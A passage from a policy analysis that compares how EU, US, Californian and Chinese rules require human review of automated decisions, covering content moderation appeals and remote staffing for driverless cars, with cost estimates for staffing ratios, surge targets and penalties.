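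A clerk who had to click "approve" without being able to see the application or change the result would clearly not satisfy these articles. A trained recruiter with both powers but only ten seconds per application is a harder case, because Article 14 sets no minimum review time or catch rate. At €30 an hour, a two-minute review costs €1 and a ten-second one costs about 8 cents. A regulator could argue that an employer who allows only ten seconds isn't supporting its reviewers, but the regulator would need evidence, such as how often those reviewers catch planted errors.

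The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were qualified and free to overrule the suggestions they were shown, but they seldom gave the right answer when a suggestion was wrong. A hospital could meet most of Article 14's conditions with reviewers who perform that badly, so the article is better at excluding reviewers who have no power to overrule a system than at ensuring that reviewers use that power when they should.

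### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act lets a platform remove a post using software alone. If the user complains, Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint, which the platform may not make "solely" by automated means. The smallest companies are exempt.

The number of mandatory reviews depends on the number of complaints rather than the number of posts, which limits the cost. At 40 cents each, human review of Facebook's 2.25 million appeals in the first half of 2025 would cost $900,000. If a model proposed every decision and a person paid $20 an hour spent five seconds confirming each one, the cost would fall to about $62,500.

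The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In their guidance, European data protection authorities don't count a token gesture, such as this kind of click, as human involvement. They say the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. If courts read the Digital Services Act in the same way, confirming every proposal unread would break the law.

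Reviewers who confirm every decision are easier to detect here than in most trades because platforms publish figures on their moderation. The Act requires them to report on complaints and automated moderation. In early 2025, users won 55 percent of their appeals against Facebook's removals for nudity, so its reviewers probably don't confirm everything. If that share fell to nearly zero while outside dispute bodies still reversed most of the cases they heard, the regulator would have good reason to investigate.

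### Remote staff in American rules and proposals

No federal rule sets how many driverless cars one person may supervise. In March 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate driverless car companies' use of remote assistants. It also announced a bill that would set standards for where assistants work, how long messages take to reach them, what qualifications they need and what companies must report. Markey sees risks to safety, national security and privacy, partly because some assistants work overseas (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*).

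The announced contents don't include a minimum number of staff. A rule on where staff work would mainly raise wages. If Waymo had to replace its assistants in the Philippines with Americans, its cost would rise from 5.9 to 8.8 cents a mile at the wages assumed earlier, a far smaller effect than that of a 3-to-1 ratio. The reporting requirement could matter more, since it could give regulators the request rates that all seven companies withheld.

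Markey's request for an investigation suits the way NHTSA works. According to *Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article, the agency finds it easier to investigate and order recalls than to write new rules, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles in the United States, whereas they need prior approval in Europe. But recalls correct vehicle defects, and it is unclear whether an understaffed control room would count as a defect.

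Huang (2026), in *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*, reported in July that federal regulators were considering looser vehicle rules and might drop the requirement for a steering wheel in fully driverless vehicles. Cars without one would have a lower capital cost, but a police officer couldn't get in and drive a stalled car away, so the operator's own staff would have more to do when a car got stuck.

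California regulates how operators of driverless cars respond but lets them decide how many staff to employ. A 2024 state law, in force since July 2026, requires an emergency telephone line for first responders and a way for people near a car to speak to someone working remotely. Operators must direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official electronic message. Police can also issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Waymo already had an emergency line when it failed during the San Francisco blackout, so requiring one achieves little unless the state also checks how quickly someone answers.

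States have also raised insurance minimums for automated driving. California requires $5 million of cover or an equivalent guarantee. This helps victims collect compensation, but the minimum is the same whether an operator has 10 or 100 vehicles per staff member. Staffing affects the cost of insurance only if insurers adjust premiums for it, and there is little public evidence of how far they do. Insurers have more leverage than Senator Markey did to find out how often a company's cars need help, because they can refuse to cover a company that won't tell them.

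### What a fixed ratio buys

The best argument for a fixed ratio is that it keeps people available for a surge. In the earlier example of 1,000 cars, suppose 100 stop at once and each needs ten minutes of a person's time. At 40 vehicles per person, about 17 of the 25 people on duty are free, so clearing the backlog takes an hour. At three vehicles per person, every stopped car gets a person immediately and the backlog clears in ten minutes. The extra staff cost about 108 million yuan a year. They would have been useful in San Francisco, but probably not in Wuhan, where the cars seem to have lost their connection.

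A staff-to-car ratio is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can count the people in a control room and the cars on the road without knowing how often the cars need help.

The main weakness of a fixed staffing ratio is that it imposes the same costs on good and bad operators. Suppose two companies have 100 cars each. Each car sends a request every two hours at the first company and every 20 minutes at the second, and each request takes a minute to handle. By the Erlang formula, the first company needs 3 people on duty to keep the share of requests that wait to about 5 percent, and the second needs 10. A rule requiring one person for every three cars makes both employ 34. Neither can then save on wages by improving its software, so the company with the worse cars has one less reason to catch up.

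A required staffing ratio can also stay in force after the working method it was written for has changed. Shanghai's measures run until October 2031, and their limit of three vehicles per person resembles a 2023 guideline for officers who watch cars continuously. Closed sites give some indication of what operators choose without such a limit. 赵 and colleagues report that seven people can monitor 100 driverless mine trucks, or about 14 trucks per person.

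Regulators could set a target for how quickly an operator must clear a surge of stopped cars, instead of a minimum number of staff. In the earlier example, clearing 100 stopped cars in half an hour took 42 people, or one for every 24 cars in the fleet. At 40 yuan an hour, that costs 40 yuan per car per day, an eighth of the cost of one person for every three cars. An operator could also meet the target with fewer people if its cars could pull over and recover by themselves. The regulator would have to test this in drills, including one in which the connection fails, because surges don't happen on ordinary days.

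### What responsibility for outcomes misses

Making operators pay for harm avoids these problems, since a company with better software has fewer crashes and pays less. But crash liability covers only part of the harm that understaffing can cause. The operators would have paid little or nothing for the stranded passengers in Wuhan or the delayed ambulance in San Francisco.

The size of the penalty matters too. If police fined 100 stopped cars 200 yuan each, the operator would pay 20,000 yuan. Raising its staff from 25 to the 42 people needed for a half-hour recovery would cost about 6 million yuan a year, so fines of that size would have almost no effect on staffing.

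Losing the right to operate is far more expensive. At Pony.ai's break-even revenue of 338 yuan per car per day, a four-month suspension of 1,000 cars would forgo about 41 million yuan, before subtracting savings on charging and other running costs. Preventing one such suspension every seven years would roughly pay for the 17 extra people, but would fall far short of paying for a 3-to-1 ratio. A credible threat of suspension could therefore persuade an operator to prepare for a surge, but only if its managers expect one and believe that more staff would help.

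Outcomes are also poor evidence about rare failures until one happens. A fleet with too few assistants can have an excellent record for years if nothing makes many cars request help at once. Courts can obtain better information, but only after somebody has been harmed and has sued. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, China's Supreme People's Court told judges in September 2026 that they may order operators to hand over complete driving data when the cause of a crash is in dispute.

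Regulators who receive data beforehand could set a different ratio of vehicles to staff for each operator. Shanghai already requires test and demonstration cars to send data continuously to a public platform and to suspend activity if the transmission fails. An operator there could use its record to support a request for more vehicles per person, up to the city's limit of three.
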